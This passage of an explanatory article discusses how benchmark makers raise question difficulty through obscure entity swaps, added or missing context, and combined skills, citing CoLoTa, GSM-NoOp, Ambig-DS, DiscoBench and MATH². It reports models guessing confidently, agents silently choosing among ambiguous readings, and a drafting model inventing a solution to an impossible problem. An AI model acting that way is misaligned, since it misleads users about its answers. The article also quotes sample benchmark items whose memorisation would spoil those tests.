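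The seed questions come from StrategyQA and CREAK, which came out in 2021, so the models may also have seen some of them with their answers. Any new question would remove that advantage, even one about famous places.

These effects could be separated by testing several versions of each item. Another paper happens to print a useful one. As its sample CoLoTa question, *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the taxi question with Vaughan named directly. Two invented control edits would complete the set:

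| Version | Question | What changed from the seed |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Could someone in Tokyo take a taxi to the Metropolitan Museum of Art? | Nothing |
| Famous swap | Could someone in Cairo take a taxi to the Louvre? | Names only, all well known |
| Long-tail swap | Could someone in Vaughan take a taxi to the Jamjuree Art Gallery? | Names only, less well known |
| Added step | Could someone in Yoko Ono's birthplace take a taxi to the Metropolitan Museum of Art? | One step, through a famous person |
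| CoLoTa version | Could someone in Victor Povzner's hometown take a taxi to the Jamjuree Art Gallery? | Less well-known names and a step |

Comparing results on the famous swap with those on the long-tail swap would estimate the effect of obscurity, and comparing results on the seed with those on the added-step version would estimate the effect of the extra step. CoLoTa includes neither comparison, and it has no human baseline.

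The group's next dataset, *CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026), comes closer to isolating popularity. It has 15,000 "why" questions, generated by filling general rules with entities from Wikidata, and is split into a popular half and a long-tail half built from the same rules. Scores differed only slightly between the halves. GPT-5.1 got 60.5% on the popular half and 57.1% on the long-tail half, and Llama-3.3-70B, which had lost 15 and 42 points on CoLoTa, went from 43.4% to 39.2%. OpenAI's o3 lost only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance even with 7,500 questions in each half.

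This suggests that popularity alone accounts for less of CoLoTa's drop than it appears to from the raw scores, but the two datasets differ in other ways. Splitting a set in half leaves many fairly obscure entities in the popular half, whereas CoLoTa's seeds are mostly about very famous ones. "Why" questions also reveal part of the answer. One example is why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah as president of South Korea. A model can give an accepted answer, that Choi didn't come to office through a public election, without knowing anything about An.

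### Is obscurity worth testing?

People do ask about obscure things. One part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of factuality tests from Google, started with questions that many users had shown interest in. It kept those on the least common topics, and of these only the ones that five open-weight models got wrong. One question asks for the boiling point of triphosgene, a chemical. Without search, Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% right and Claude 4.5 Opus about 31%. People who rely on a model's memory for such questions need to know how often it is wrong.

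Obscure names also expose guessing. O1 answered 97% of CoLoTa's questions and got 30% of the full set wrong, so it rarely declined a question that it couldn't answer correctly. On the FACTS questions about uncommon topics, GPT-5 declined 13.3% and o3 declined 1.9%. O3 scored slightly higher overall, but GPT-5 was right in 64.3% of the answers it gave, compared with 58.2% for o3. A benchmark of famous names would have shown less of this difference, because the models would have answered most of the questions correctly.

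The main objection to swapping in obscure names is that it mostly tests memory. Hardly anyone knows where Victor Povzner comes from, so a human baseline without reference books would be close to guessing. Given the facts, almost anyone could answer the taxi question. CoLoTa presents the task as a test of commonsense reasoning, but the swap makes the reasoning little harder. A model that passes the original question and fails the rewritten one probably doesn't know where the gallery is.

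The objection is strong if the benchmark is meant to measure reasoning, but much weaker if it is meant to test a model's knowledge, or whether the model answers "I don't know" when it lacks that knowledge. The true/false format is a poor choice for this second purpose because half of all blind guesses count as correct. Cheng and colleagues avoided yes/no answers for this reason and asked for names, numbers and dates.

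### When models can search

If a model can look up Povzner and the gallery, the taxi question becomes easy. Search should therefore remove much of the difficulty added by swapping in obscure names, and early results supported this. In 2022, Mallen and colleagues added one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph to each of their questions, and GPT-3's answers changed from wrong to right on 17% of them. Another 10% changed from right to wrong, mostly because the retrieved text didn't contain the answer. The gains were largest for obscure entities. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) found that giving a model a relevant document from its own training data greatly reduced its trouble with rare facts.

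However, *With Argus Eyes* (2026) found that retrieval systems are themselves systematically worse at finding little-known entities. Search also helped only modestly on CulturALL.

FACTS Search, another part of the Google suite, tests models with a search tool. People wrote 328 of its 1,884 questions, a subset called Hard Tail. The writers had to avoid questions that could be answered from the first page of results of a single search, and to confirm that Gemini 1.5 failed even with search. Later, the makers removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search.

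A "Hard Tail" question can be about a famous person. One asks how many solo studio albums the person with the most-followed Instagram account in 2017 had released before reaching that position. It is hard because the reader has to identify Selena Gomez from the description and then check dates, so questions like this are closer to the multi-step ones than to CoLoTa's name swaps. Human writers who had to defeat a search engine apparently couldn't rely on unfamiliar names alone.

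Cheng and colleagues don't report separate scores for Hard Tail. On FACTS Search as a whole, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8%, GPT-5 77.7% and Claude 4.5 Opus 73.2%. Claude scored less than half as high on the questions in the suite that models answer without search, but those are different questions, so the gap doesn't measure how much search helped.

In one comparison on a single set of questions, search helped only a little. Nearly half of FACTS Search consists of questions about little-known entities, each reworded to describe the main entity instead of naming it, as "Yoko Ono's spouse" describes John Lennon. The Gemini models available when these questions were written got 30% without search and 38% with it. Those models are now old, and Gemini 3 Pro must do much better on these questions, given its score on the full set. The small gain still shows that access to search isn't enough if a model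 uses it badly. To learn how much of the original drop on CoLoTa remains for current models, someone would need to run them on its queries with and without search.

### Checking a swap

The substitute has to match the original in whatever the question depends on. Guo and colleagues replaced politicians with politicians and nuns with a nun, but a shared type isn't always enough. The Chatham Islands, for example, have an unusual time zone. CoLoTa's annotators wrote out the general rule behind each answer and the facts it needs, which provides a good way to check a substitute. If the rule no longer works with the new name, or needs an extra fact, the edit has changed more than the name.

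The name itself may also give the answer away. One rule in the forerunner concerns whether Rodney Strasser would ask for a quinceañera, the party for a Latin American girl's fifteenth birthday. A model can guess that someone called Rodney wouldn't, without knowing anything about Strasser. Benchmark makers can test for this by replacing the name with an invented one in the same style. If models still give the reference answer much more often than chance, the question doesn't depend on knowing the entity.

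The name should also be unique. CoLoTa records a Wikidata identifier for each entity, but the query contains only the name, so the identifier doesn't help a model choose between two people with the same name. *Wikidata Search Traces* (2026) describes a procedure for choosing entities that excludes disambiguation pages, which list several meanings of a name. That wouldn't exclude Waitangi, because the settlement in the Chatham Islands has its own entry. Someone has to search for the name and, if others share it, add a short description, such as "the diver", that doesn't reveal the answer.

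Facts about obscure entities need more careful checking because fewer people have corrected their records. The same procedure requires every entity to have at least one linked page on Wikipedia or a sister site, and enough recorded facts to build a question from. Entries can still conflict. Klein and Ohnemus found a CoLoTa question that asks whether any of the writer Mahmoud Dowlatabadi's works share a genre with the novel *The Makioka Sisters*. Wikidata gives his own genre as the short story, but lists one of his notable works as a novel. Four models relied only on the first entry and gave the wrong answer. When the reference answer is "no", a missing entry could also make that answer wrong. For example, Wikidata may list only two of a person's four children.

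For FACTS Search, three people independently checked whether each question's answer was correct, whether any other answer would also fit, and whether the answer was likely to change within five years. FACTS Search kept only questions that passed all three checks with all three people. A question about where a diver was born should pass the last check easily, but one about the team he trains with might not.

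It also helps to check with a second measure that the new name is obscure. Guo and colleagues often compared the number of Google results for the old and new names, and page views would also work. Either measure would probably have shown that Kim Dae-jung isn't obscure.

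## Adding and removing context: distracting details, deciding details and missing details

CoLoTa's rewriters mainly changed who or what a question was about. An editor can also keep the subject and change the circumstances. CulturALL's instructions list changing the context as a single technique, but some changes can raise scores and others can lower them.

Suppose an invented country, Ruritania, lets holders of Chilean passports visit for up to 30 days without a visa. All other foreigners need one, and so does anyone who will do paid work there. An editor could change a question about these rules in four ways:

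| Edit | Wording | Answer | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed item) | Ana is from Chile and is going to Ruritania for a three-week holiday. Does she need a visa? | No | |
| Deciding detail added | The seed, plus "A hotel there is paying her to sing on two evenings." | Yes | Lower: another rule applies |
| Distracting detail added | The seed, plus "She needed a visa for her last holiday, in India." | No | Lower, if the answerer thinks India matters |
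| Clarifying detail added | The seed, with "is from Chile and has only a Chilean passport" | No | Higher: only one reading is left |
| Needed detail removed | Ana is going to Ruritania for a three-week holiday. Does she need a visa? | Depends on her passport | Lower: no single answer is correct |

The seed question is slightly ambiguous because someone from Chile may travel on another passport. Naming the passport makes the question easier and more valid. The hotel job makes it harder in the way a benchmark maker usually wants. People could disagree about whether the trip to India does too.

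### Details that change the answer

Many experiments on added details start from GSM8K, a 2021 set of over 8,000 school arithmetic problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and filled each with 50 different sets of names and numbers. It then added versions with one or two more clauses that affect the calculation.

One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31. An extra clause lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which makes the answer $24. A second clause then takes 25% off any bill over $10, which makes the answer $18.

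The table gives the results for four 2024 models. Its last column is for a version with a distracting clause instead.

| Model | Template | One deciding clause | Two deciding clauses | Distracting clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

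The deciding clauses made the problems much harder for Gemma, a small open model, and slightly harder for GPT-4o. They made no clear difference for o1-preview, the strongest of the four models.

Length alone explains little of the drop in accuracy from adding a deciding clause. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) tested this by adding filler of the same length as the clause. Accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the original when models answered directly and within 1.6 points when they reasoned step by step.

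### Details that change nothing

Distracting clauses lowered scores far more than deciding ones, even though they left the correct calculation unchanged. Irrelevant details also lowered older models' scores. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved and added one irrelevant sentence to each. They varied the sentence's topic, names and numbers to make 58,052 versions, a set called GSM-IC. Reasoning step by step, Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022, solved 95.0% of the original problems but only 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 GSM-IC versions.

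In one problem, Jeanne has five tickets and needs 13 for three fairground rides. One version adds that her neighbour rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day. Jeanne needs eight more tickets, so a model that copied the irrelevant number would get this version right. Editors who add numbers need to check that they don't match the correct answer.

Sentences close to the problem's topic lowered accuracy the most, to 63.1%, but off-topic sentences, such as one giving somebody's shoe size, still lowered it to 80.7%. Part of this drop may have occurred because Codex had solved some of the chosen problems by luck, since with the same prompt it solved only about 60% of the larger set they came from.

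Shi and colleagues also counted how many of the 100 problems Codex solved in every version. Even with the best basic prompting method, it solved only 18% of them in every version. But the sample had about 40 versions of each problem, so even a model with an independent 98% chance of solving each version would solve every version of only 45% of the problems.

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote more tempting distractions for their version, GSM-NoOp. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The researchers saw such errors as a sign that models imitate solutions from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

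The models may also treat a stated detail as relevant because in school problems and ordinary conversation it usually is. This excuses some errors better than others. Small kiwis still count as kiwis, so there is little reason to subtract them. Another item asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $60, because giving food away doesn't change what it cost. Both o1 models left out the donated food and answered $39. This mistake is more reasonable because the word "if" presents the donation as a condition of the question, so some of the item's difficulty may be spurious.

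The evidence on this explanation is mixed. Telling Codex that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy on GSM-IC from 72.4% to 77.8%, which suggests that some errors came from a wrong assumption about what the question wanted. But Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight solved versions of the same problem without the distracting clause, which should have made the intended method obvious, and this helped some models a lot and others barely at all. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information also made children and some adults less accurate. A human baseline on the NoOp items would show how many people leave out the donated loaves, but Mirzadeh and colleagues don't report one.

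The 2026 study that tested filler also rebuilt the NoOp experiment with a control edit. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed new distracting clauses, and the same procedure produced neutral clauses of equal length, containing the same number as the distracting ones. When models reasoned step by step, the neutral clauses lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, about half as much as the distracting clauses did. Neutral clauses without a number made no detectable difference. About half of the NoOp drop in accuracy therefore came from adding another number to the problem, and the other half from making that number seem relevant.

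The scores on the original NoOp items are from 2024, and current models may do much better on them. But irrelevant details still often led two later models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, to wrong answers on *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school problems in Bangla. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on problems with strong distractions made models more accurate, including on unfamiliar kinds of problem. This suggests that the weakness arises partly because most training problems contain only the information needed to solve them.

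### Stable averages, unstable answers

Irrelevant text can also change many individual answers while leaving the average score almost the same. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) put about 21,000 characters of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. It tested eight models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Each model answered every question 20 times with the made-up words and 20 times without them.

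For question *i*, let $\Delta_i$ be the model's accuracy with the nonsense minus its accuracy without it. The usual change in score is the average of these differences over all *N* questions. Zhang and colleagues also calculate the instability, which ignores their direction:

$$\text{average change} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i, \qquad \text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|$$

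If accuracy falls from 90% to 50% on one question and rises from 50% to 90% on another, the average change is zero and the instability is 40 points. A third measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average drop among the 10% of questions where accuracy fell the most.

Measured instability will be above zero even if the nonsense has no effect. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, its scores on two sets of 20 tries will typically differ by about 13 points. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by resampling the answers models gave without the nonsense, then subtracted it. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, they measured an instability of 6.7 points and subtracted 2.1 for noise.

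These are the corrected results on MMLU-Pro for four of the models:

| Model | Accuracy without nonsense | Average change (points) | Instability (points) | Drop in the worst tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The average change was small in most of the other tests too, though Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Some of the improvements look odd. One question was which of several vowels has no vertical axis of symmetry. Without the nonsense, GPT-5.4 chose Z, which isn't a vowel, and with it correctly chose E.

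Zhang and colleagues had three models flag questions that were ambiguous or lacked necessary information, and 42% of the questions got at least one flag. The number of flags had almost no correlation with the size or direction of GPT-5.4's changes, even though a small disturbance could tip a model from one reading of an ambiguous question to another. The changes tended to be larger on questions that GPT-5.4 sometimes got right and sometimes wrong without the nonsense, with a correlation of 0.21, but this uncertainty didn't predict their direction. Because the flags came from models rather than subject experts, they may have missed real ambiguities. Still, a benchmark maker can't assume that a question is ambiguous just because a model's answer to it flips.

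Different models also changed on different questions, and on MMLU-Pro the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. If many models start getting the same questions wrong after an edit, this kind of instability is therefore an unlikely cause, and the maker should look at what the edit added. If each model gets a different handful of questions newly wrong and about as many newly right, the edit has probably added little difficulty.

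Adding even ten tokens of nonsense, about the length of a short sentence, caused measurable instability, so adding an ordinary detail could too. Step-by-step reasoning reduces this instability, which fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points for GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro.

### Details that clear up the question

Question writers often leave out assumptions that seem obvious to them. In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, Majurski and Matuszek (2026) had language models rewrite questions from 15 datasets to state such assumptions, and tested 19 models on both versions. Accuracy rose by 13 percentage points on average. One of the largest gains was on a set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of very hard, expert-written questions, where GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 13.9% to 37.2%.

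A rewritten question could be easier because it gives the answer away, and Majurski and Matuszek took several precautions against this. The rewriting model drew on a background passage from which a model had removed the answer. Putting this passage in front of the original questions didn't consistently raise accuracy, which suggests that the removal mostly worked. Another model then discarded rewrites that differed too much from the original question or gave away more of the answer than it did. The reference answers stayed the same.

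The weak point is that the rewriting model's input also included the reference answer. The model had instructions not to reveal the answer, but the answer could still influence which details it added. One original question was what kind of lasers use zinc sulfide crystals. The rewritten question was which part of the electromagnetic spectrum those lasers operate in. The background passage mentions the lasers but not the spectrum, so the reference to the spectrum probably came from the answer.

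This can be a good edit for a benchmark. The maker knows the answer, but the original wording also allows others, such as "solid-state lasers". The new wording rules those out without giving the answer away, although it narrows the choice to a few parts of the spectrum.

The leak matters more for Majurski and Matuszek's other aim, helping search systems by rewriting users' questions, because such a system doesn't know the answer in advance. When Majurski and Matuszek had the tested model rewrite and answer each question in one go, the gain disappeared. They conclude that rewriting and answering need to be separate steps. But the model presumably didn't see the reference answer in this test, so the gain would also have disappeared if it had come from a leak. Repeating the experiment with a separate rewriting model that never sees the answer would help distinguish the two explanations.

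On the Humanity's Last Exam questions, rewriting did not consistently help more than giving models the original question with the background passage, so some of the gain there may come from added facts rather than clearer wording. The 13-point average probably overstates how much unclear wording had lowered the original scores.

### Details that are missing

A question that leaves out a needed detail is faulty if the model has to answer at once and only one answer is marked correct. It can be a fair test if the model can ask for the detail and the scoring reflects whether it asks.

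Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ambig-DS* with data-analysis tasks for AI agents. In 51 tasks they hid which quantity the agent should predict, and in 61 others they hid how the benchmark would score the prediction. One original task asks the agent to predict the number of bicycle rentals from a table with a column called "count". The ambiguous version renames this column "val_1", adds a plausible decoy called "val_2", and asks the agent to predict "value". In a third condition, the agent can ask one question about the ambiguous version before it starts, and a model answers truthfully.

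Where the quantity was unclear, GPT-5.4's average score fell from 0.61 on the complete tasks to 0.32 on the ambiguous ones, then recovered to 0.52 when the agent could ask questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.64 to 0.49 and recovered to 0.60.

Without the chance to ask, the five agents predicted the wrong quantity in 39% to 63% of runs. An agent that always picked "val_1" would have been wrong 39% of the time, since that was the right column in 31 of the 51 tasks. The error rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the agents analyse data. It is more worrying that, for every agent, at most 4% of final answers flagged the choice in a way that would let the user change it.

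Stoisser and colleagues checked each edit against four conditions, which other editors could use too. The task must have at least two reasonable readings, and nothing else in the prompt or data may show which one is right. The choice between them must affect what a competent person would do. The edit must also leave the rest of the task unchanged.

A fair test of whether agents ask for missing details also needs the complete versions of the tasks, because an agent that always asks would look perfect on the ambiguous ones. With a prompt that discouraged unnecessary questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on 94% of the tasks with an unclear quantity and on none of the complete versions. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-5.4 never asked about a missing scoring rule.

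Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, built a similar test for web search, called DiscoBench. It has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, with 463 planted ambiguities. They made most of these by replacing a detail that identified one person or thing with a detail that several shared. About a quarter are instead factual errors in the question. For each ambiguity, they prepared a clue that settles it, and a model playing the user gives the clue if the agent asks. Human annotators checked the questions and clues.

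Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 81.0% of the questions correctly without the ambiguities and 40.8% with them, even though it could ask about them. Four other models lost between 27 and 39 points. When models searched first and then asked, they got past 93.4% of the ambiguous steps on average. When they guessed instead, they got past 56.5% after little searching and 51.9% after a lot, so more searching didn't make up for the missing detail. The benefit of asking is less certain, because models chose when to ask and may have done so mostly where the ambiguity was easy to notice and resolve.

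Tao and colleagues also give separate scores for whether a model notices an ambiguity and how good its questions are. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but nearly 95% of them were good. Its overall accuracy of 12.3% does not show this difference.

In both benchmarks, the details are missing on purpose and the agent can ask someone for them. Auditors of other agent benchmarks find tasks that leave out a needed detail by accident, and a wrong guess on those tasks counts as a failure.

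### A test for the editor

Before accepting a change to the context, an editor can write one sentence saying how it affects the answer or the reasoning. For Ana's hotel job, the sentence could be "The answer changes from no to yes, because paid work requires a visa." A detail can also add difficulty without changing the answer. If the question gave Ana's arrival and departure dates instead of "three-week", the sentence would be "The answer is still no, but the answerer has to count the days."

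The editor could write only that someone might wrongly think the trip to India matters. That item tests whether models can ignore a distraction, so its results should be reported separately, alongside those for a neutral sentence of the same length. For the Chilean passport, the editor would write that it rules out a second nationality. The editor should keep that detail but not count the edit as added difficulty.

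An editor who removes a detail has to write a sentence explaining how the answerer can still reach the one correct answer. If the editor cuts Chile from the question and nothing else identifies Ana's passport, the editor can't write that sentence and has to put Chile back, unless the model can ask for the missing detail and the benchmark scores whether it does.

Someone who hasn't seen the editor's sentence should then answer the edited question and explain their reasoning. If they use the detail differently from what the editor wrote, or ignore one that should matter, the wording or the reference answer needs rechecking. A few such readers could have shown whether the donation question was misleading before any model was tested on it.

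## Combining two skills or facts in one question: MATH² and multi-step search questions

Ana's singing job made a question harder by adding a second rule. An editor can also take the second part from another question and combine it with the first. Scores usually fall because the answerer now has two chances to go wrong. Combining the parts may also be hard in itself, but benchmark makers can tell only by testing each part separately.

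### Joining and chaining

An editor can join two questions or chain them. In a joined question, the answerer works out each part independently and combines the results at the end. For example, the answer to "What is the sum of the ages at which Rosalind Franklin and Nikola Tesla died?" is 37 + 86 = 123. In a chained question, the answerer needs the result of one part to work out the next. To answer "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died?", they must first find that he died at 86, and then that element 86 is radon. Researchers call each step of a chain a hop (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022, *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*).

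As with the entry rules for Hong Kong and Bangkok, a model that gets each part right 80% of the time gets both right 64% of the time if its errors are independent, even though the question tests no new ability. If the errors aren't independent, the figure could range from 60%, when the model never misses both parts of the same question, to 80%, when it always misses both or neither. The two averages are therefore not enough to tell how much of a drop comes from combining.

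An extra step can make a question much harder for a model that has to answer immediately. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) tested models without letting them write out any reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro correctly added two facts, such as two ages at death, 89.0% of the time, but when it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, it was right only 36.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 85.7% to 7.3%. Both models know the periodic table, so most of the drop must come from the extra step. Gemini's figures are less certain because its reasoning can't be turned off, so Greenblatt had to use a workaround.

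A combined question also inherits any fault in its parts. One of Greenblatt's sums adds Franklin's age at death to the number of crusades to the Holy Land. Historians disagree on how many crusades there were, so the sum has no single correct answer.

### The compositionality gap

The *compositionality gap* separates failures to combine from failures on the parts. It is the share of failures on the whole question among the cases where the model answers every part correctly:

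$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{all parts right, whole wrong}}{\text{all parts right}}$$

Suppose a model takes 100 combined questions. It gets the first part right in 80, the second part right in 80, and both right in 64, but it answers only 48 of those 64 questions correctly. The gap is 16/64, or 25%. If the model also fails every question where it missed a part, its score drops from 80% on each part to 48% on the combined questions. Half of that drop occurs because errors on the two parts compound, and the other half because the model fails to combine parts it got right.

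Press and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022 using two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. GPT-3 models often failed these questions even when they could answer each part separately.

Later models still show a gap, though it tends to be smaller in larger models. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap on four tasks, such as going from a book to its author's birth year. It fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest. It was 49% for GPT-4o but 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same period. The prompts showed ten input-output pairs instead of asking a question in words, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-3.

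Very small models still have trouble combining facts. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered only 12 of 20 two-step questions, although it answered all 40 of their parts correctly when asked them separately. The small models in this study typically stopped halfway, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

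A model may also get a part right once by luck and miss it when it comes up again inside the combined question. The usual measure counts this as a failure to combine. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, therefore required a model to answer questions about each fact consistently across several wordings, and then to answer each part correctly on its own. This stricter rule removed 15% to 44% of the cases the usual measure would have counted.

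Even so, three models that knew the facts about equally well differed greatly in how well they combined them. On two-fact questions, such as whether the telephone or flight came first, Qwen3-8B failed none of 17, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 3 of 25 and DeepHermes-3 failed 9 of 19. The number of facts did not predict difficulty well. Among four-fact questions, Qwen3-8B failed 5 of 13 about what came next in time, but 13 of 14 that involved ranking events.

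Letting the models write out their reasoning cut these failures to between a third and a fifth. Combining two easy facts may therefore add a lot of difficulty for a model that answers immediately, but much less for one that reasons first.

### How models and people made MATH²

*MATH²* is a set of 210 questions that each combine two mathematical skills. In *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions*, Shah and colleagues (2024) had models draft the questions from random pairs of skills, and people then checked and edited the drafts. A 2025 revision added scores for newer models.

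The skills come from MATH, a 2021 benchmark of competition problems. A model had sorted these problems into 114 skills, such as modular arithmetic or circle geometry, and Shah and colleagues dropped a few very simple skills. For each draft question, they paired one skill from algebra or pre-algebra with another from a different part of MATH.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote 116 of the 210 drafts that became final questions, and three other 2024 models wrote the rest. The drafting model first checked that the two skills weren't too similar, then wrote a question that needed both. Next it tried to solve the question while looking for flaws, and judged it against seven criteria, including clarity and a single exact answer. Finally it solved the question four more times. Shah and colleagues discarded the draft if all four answers differed, since that suggests the question is ambiguous.

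Graduate students in computer science reviewed 813 of the surviving drafts and kept 210, about a quarter. They rejected the others as wrong or "a bit too easy", even allowing for edits. To judge difficulty, they sometimes looked at how leading models approached a question, so the selection depended partly on how those models behaved.

The most common fault was that a draft question barely used one of its two skills. For example, one draft was meant to combine geometry with ratios. It describes two paths, each one metre wide, that cross in a square garden and cover 36 square metres in total, and asks for the garden's side length. The paths cover 2*s* − 1 square metres, where *s* is the side length in metres, so the answer is 18.5 metres. The problem is valid, but it barely uses ratios.

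Some draft questions had no solution, but the model invented one. In one case the algebra led to sin θ = 2, which is impossible because a sine is never larger than 1. The model replaced the 2 with 1, the closest possible value, and continued.

### Making calculation impractical

Annotators also looked for small changes that would make a question much harder for models while leaving an easy or elegant solution for people. One draft question was to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime divisors of 15⁴ + 16⁴. A model can solve this by plain calculation, since the number is 116,161, or 17 × 6,833, which gives an answer of 6,850.

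The annotator changed the question to the sum of the two smallest prime divisors of 23¹⁷ + 17¹⁷. That number has 24 digits, which makes direct calculation impractical, but there is a short route:

1. Both powers are odd, so their sum is even and 2 divides it.
2. When *n* is odd, *a* + *b* always divides *aⁿ* + *bⁿ*. So 23 + 17 = 40 divides the sum, and therefore 5 does too.
3. The only prime between 2 and 5 is 3. Both 23 and 17 leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and so do their 17th powers. The sum leaves a remainder of 1, so 3 doesn't divide it.

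The answer is 2 + 5 = 7. The annotator also had to stop asking for the largest prime divisor, because finding it would have meant factoring the whole number. The edit adds much less difficulty for a model that can run code, because it could test 2, 3 and 5 in one line.

Another draft defined a sequence by *a*₁ = 1 and *a*ₙ₊₁ = 2*a*ₙ + *n*, and asked for the product of its first five terms. These are 1, 3, 8, 19 and 42, so the answer is 19,152. The edited sequence starts at *a*₁ = 2, and each later term is *a*ₙ = 2ⁿ⁻¹ + *a*ₙ₋₁ + *n*. The question is now the base-2 logarithm of *a*₅₀₀, rounded down. Adding up the steps gives

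$$a_n = 2^n + \frac{n(n+1)}{2} - 1$$

so *a*₅₀₀ is 2⁵⁰⁰ plus 125,249. The second number is tiny compared with the first, and the answer is 500. On a similar edited question, one leading model gave up because of the size of the calculation, and another relied on a numerical approximation and got it wrong.

Both edits make the question harder by requiring the solver to find a pattern instead of calculating, not by adding a third skill to the combination.

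A third edit shows how such a change can introduce a fault. A container starts with half a litre of water, and each minute a scientist adds half of the current amount. The question asks for the smallest positive whole number *n* such that the number of litres is never between *n* and *n* + 1. At the end of each minute the container holds 0.75, 1.13, 1.69, 2.53, 3.80 and then 5.70 litres. None of these lies between 4 and 5, so the intended answer is presumably 4. But water poured into a container passes through every amount in between, so the question has no answer if taken literally. The wording should specify that only the amounts at the end of each minute count.

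### The square of the MATH score

All 25 models that Shah and colleagues tested scored lower on MATH² than on MATH. The score on MATH² was usually close to the square of the score on MATH. Shah and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Let *s*ᵢ be a model's success rate with skill *i*. Its MATH score *X* is roughly the average of these rates. If a question needs skills *i* and *j*, the chance of success is *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ, so the MATH² score *Y* is the average of these products:

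$$X \approx \operatorname{average}(s_i), \qquad Y \approx \operatorname{average}(s_i s_j) \approx X^2$$

This assumes that success with one skill doesn't affect the chance of success with the other, and that skills are paired at random. Suppose a model has a 90% success rate with half the skills and 50% with the rest, so *X* is 70%. Random pairs give an average of 49%, which is 70% squared. If each question paired two strong skills or two weak ones, the average would be 53%, and if each paired a strong skill with a weak one, it would be 45%.

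The match is good for three of the 2024 models. For a fairer comparison, Shah and colleagues assembled a subset of 2,983 MATH problems with a mix of skills similar to that of MATH². The match is weaker when the MATH score comes from this subset.

| Model | MATH² | MATH | Square | Matched MATH subset | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.29% | 77.54% | 60.12% | 80.21% | 64.34% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.52% | 71.95% | 51.77% | 75.22% | 56.58% |
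| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.76% | 81.93% | 67.13% | 83.35% | 69.47% |

The standard error of a MATH² score is about 3.4 points, so the first set of squares fits all three models. The second set is 4 to 7 points too high. People kept only a quarter of the drafts they reviewed and favoured difficult ones, which may explain why the questions are a little harder than the multiplication predicts.

A benchmark that was harder by the same amount for every model would also lower every score. In the item response model with equal discrimination, such a shift multiplies each model's odds of success by the same factor, so a shift that takes GPT-4o from 77.54% to 60.29% would take Llama-3-8B from 22.67% to about 11%. Llama-3-8B scored 5.24%, much closer to the 5.14% given by squaring 22.67%. The weaker models' results therefore give some support to the two-skill explanation.

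If that explanation is right, combining the skills added no difficulty of its own. A model whose score is exactly the square of its MATH score fails only when it fails on one of the skills, so its compositionality gap is zero. Shah and colleagues treat the relationship as evidence that the questions need two distinct skills. It may well be, but needing two skills doesn't mean that combining them is hard.

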